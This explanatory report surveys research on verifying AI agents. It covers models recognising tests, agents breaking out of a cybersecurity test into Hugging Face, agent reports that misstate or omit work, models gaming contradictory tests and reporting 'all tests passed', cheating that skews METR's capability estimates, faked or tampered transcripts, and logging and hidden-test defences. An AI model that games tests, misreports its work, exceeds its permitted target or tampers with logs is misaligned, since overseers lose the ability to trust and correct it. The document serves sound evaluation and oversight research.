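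A high awareness score is therefore a reason to doubt a good test record, but it doesn't show that the record is misleading. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

### Why more passes may add little

Suppose you think a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model never misbehaves. An unsafe one misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never in those it recognises as tests. The model now passes 100 tests:

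| How well an unsafe model recognises the tests | Its chance of passing all 100 | Probability that this model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Never recognises one | 0.003% | over 99.99% |
| Recognises each one separately with probability 90% | 37% | 73% |
| Has a 90% chance of recognising them all, and otherwise recognises none | 90% | 53% |
| Always recognises them | 100% | 50% |

If the tests all vary one scenario, a model that recognises one as a test will probably recognise the rest, as in the third row. Even a million passes would then leave the probability at 53%. Ten tests with unrelated designs, each of which the model has a separate 90% chance of recognising, would give about as much evidence as those million passes. An adviser who is honest only about small bets poses the same problem.

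OpenAI's results for Astra show how hard such a record can be to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to raise their scores. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, but it also mentions being tested more often than Sol does, so some or all of the drop may come from it recognising such tests. A revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

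A few incidents can change an assessment more than many passed tests. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It discussed the change in its August 2026 Risk Report.

Testers can also make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. In a method described by Li and colleagues, the tester removes the last reply from a real conversation and has the new model write another. But the earlier replies still carry the style of the model that wrote them, and traces of that style remained even when the researchers replaced the last nine messages.

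### What an agent's report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which software developers used coding agents. They compared three records:

- the *plan*, in which the agent states what it will do
- the *log*, a list of the agent's actions that the surrounding software records automatically
- the *report*, the agent's final message to the user

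The agent writes the plan and the report, but not the log. The researchers compared the three by sorting the actions in each into six types, such as reading a file, changing a file or running a command.

A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of its session's actions. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone, it scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

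These low figures mostly reflect brevity. Each claim could match only one action, so a report with four claims could cover at most 7% of 59 actions, however honest it was. Few users would want to read about all 59. A greater worry is that an incomplete report is such a weak sign of bad work. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

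The researchers also examined whether reports describe the plan instead of the work. They took the share of a report's actions that appeared in the same order in the plan, and subtracted the share that appeared in the same order in the log. The typical result was zero, so reports did not generally match the plan better than the log. But the result rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55, and the lengths of the plan, log and report explained little of this. When an agent had abandoned most of its plan, its report tended to match the plan better than the log. The log is therefore a better source than the report for checking whether an agent departed from its plan. Because this comparison uses only types of action, it can't show that a particular claim is false or that the agent meant to mislead anyone.

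Checking particular claims proved harder. The researchers used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of the claims by hand. The model judged 67% of the 99 to be supported, but the human checker judged only 36% to be. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. They had chosen the 99 claims to cover different verdicts, so the 36% isn't an estimate for reports in general. In one unsupported claim, the agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them.

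### True reports that mislead

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) applied theories of human crime to AI agents. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, the program had to ignore punctuation and capital letters when checking whether a phrase reads the same backwards, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification and not to change the test file, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

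The researchers counted an agent as cheating if it edited the test file or made its program give the wrong answer that the bad test required. Each model made 120 attempts:

| Model | Attempts with cheating | Of these, reports that clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
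| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |

The two Claude models reported the conflict in 238 of their 240 attempts. When the other models cheated, they mentioned the conflict in their reasoning 97% of the time, so they had nearly always noticed it too. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every shortcut when asked about 200 imaginary dilemmas, would change its program to satisfy the bad test and then report that all five tests passed. This was true, but a user would take it to mean that the program worked as specified.

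"Cheating" may be a harsh word for choosing between conflicting instructions. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority and a note that reporting a conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts. But the conflict is a weaker excuse for what the models reported than for the programs they wrote, because an agent could satisfy the bad test and still tell the user about it, as Kimi K3 usually did.

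Some models also cheated less when told that a human auditor would review every change. Kimi K3's cheating fell from 95% to 43% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 97% to 75%, but DeepSeek's and Qwen's hardly changed. Across the five models in the original plan, the effect could have been due to chance.

The Claude models' 238 out of 240 comes from small artificial tasks that a model might recognise as tests. Anthropic wrote in its system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 that the model was much less likely than previous models to fail to report flawed code, but also gave "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness. Ozer and Nti used Claude to help write their data-collection code and proofread their paper, so they published the code and transcripts for others to check.

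### One model, three results

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

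| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success rewards a skill the task wasn't meant to measure, and excluding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Under all three rules, any cheating that METR missed still counts as success.

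METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading systems, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had provided. So even this outside assessment relied to some extent on the developer's own reported results.

### Logs that the agent can't edit

An automatic log is better evidence than an agent's report, but it may still be incomplete. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent runs a script, its usual log shows only the command, not what the script did. The paper's system records every program that starts, every file it opens and every outside computer it contacts. It gets this information from the operating system, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account.

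Researchers recorded agents on 77 tasks, running each task three times. The recordings showed problems that a list of passed tests would not. Even among tasks where all three runs passed, agents did things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the files used for grading in 7%.

A user of such a log has to trust whoever runs the recorder and trust that the agent can't access it. Ozer and Nti cite an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in that found fake records of actions in about 7% of transcripts. At least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some agents tried to alter the local logs, but the investigators did not have to rely on those logs.

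Someone also has to interpret the log. The language model that checked claims for Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich was given the log but still accepted the agents' claims too readily. Fixed rules avoid that leniency, but they catch only what the people who wrote them thought of. In a separate trial, the general rules in AgentSpy detected four of five categories of attack, with no false alarms in 50 runs. A log can also show that an agent opened a grading file without showing why.

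### Hidden tests

Hidden tests check the finished work, so nobody has to reconstruct what the agent did. Ozer and Nti recommend them because locking the test file would not have stopped most of the cheating they saw. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini and Kimi changed their own programs to fit the test file and never edited the file itself.

Whether hidden tests catch a cheat depends on which inputs they use. In one task, Gemini wrote a program that gave the wrong answer only for the input in the bad test and worked correctly for everything else. The program would have passed hidden tests that used other inputs. To catch the cheat, the checker would have had to test the same input against the specification or read the program.

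Anyone relying on hidden tests therefore has to trust that whoever wrote them understood the specification and covered the cases that matter, and that the tests stayed hidden. Secrecy isn't guaranteed, since METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol obtaining information about hidden tests. A correct result also wouldn't show whether the agent had done something else along the way, such as opening files it didn't need.

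### Outside investigators

An outside investigator can examine logs, design new tests and question the developer. But the developer usually decides what the investigator sees. For its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received access to the model, its full reasoning and information about incidents inside OpenAI. METR could not tell from this whether OpenAI had noticed every incident.

METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says that both sides understood this review to be about confidential information, and that it did not change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on. Readers have to trust METR's account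 of the review and trust that OpenAI would have allowed an unfavourable conclusion.

METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI had caught and shared examples, because this suggests OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR says it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less. Such a model might have improved, or its training might have taught it to avoid detection. METR doesn't think tests before release can settle which, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.
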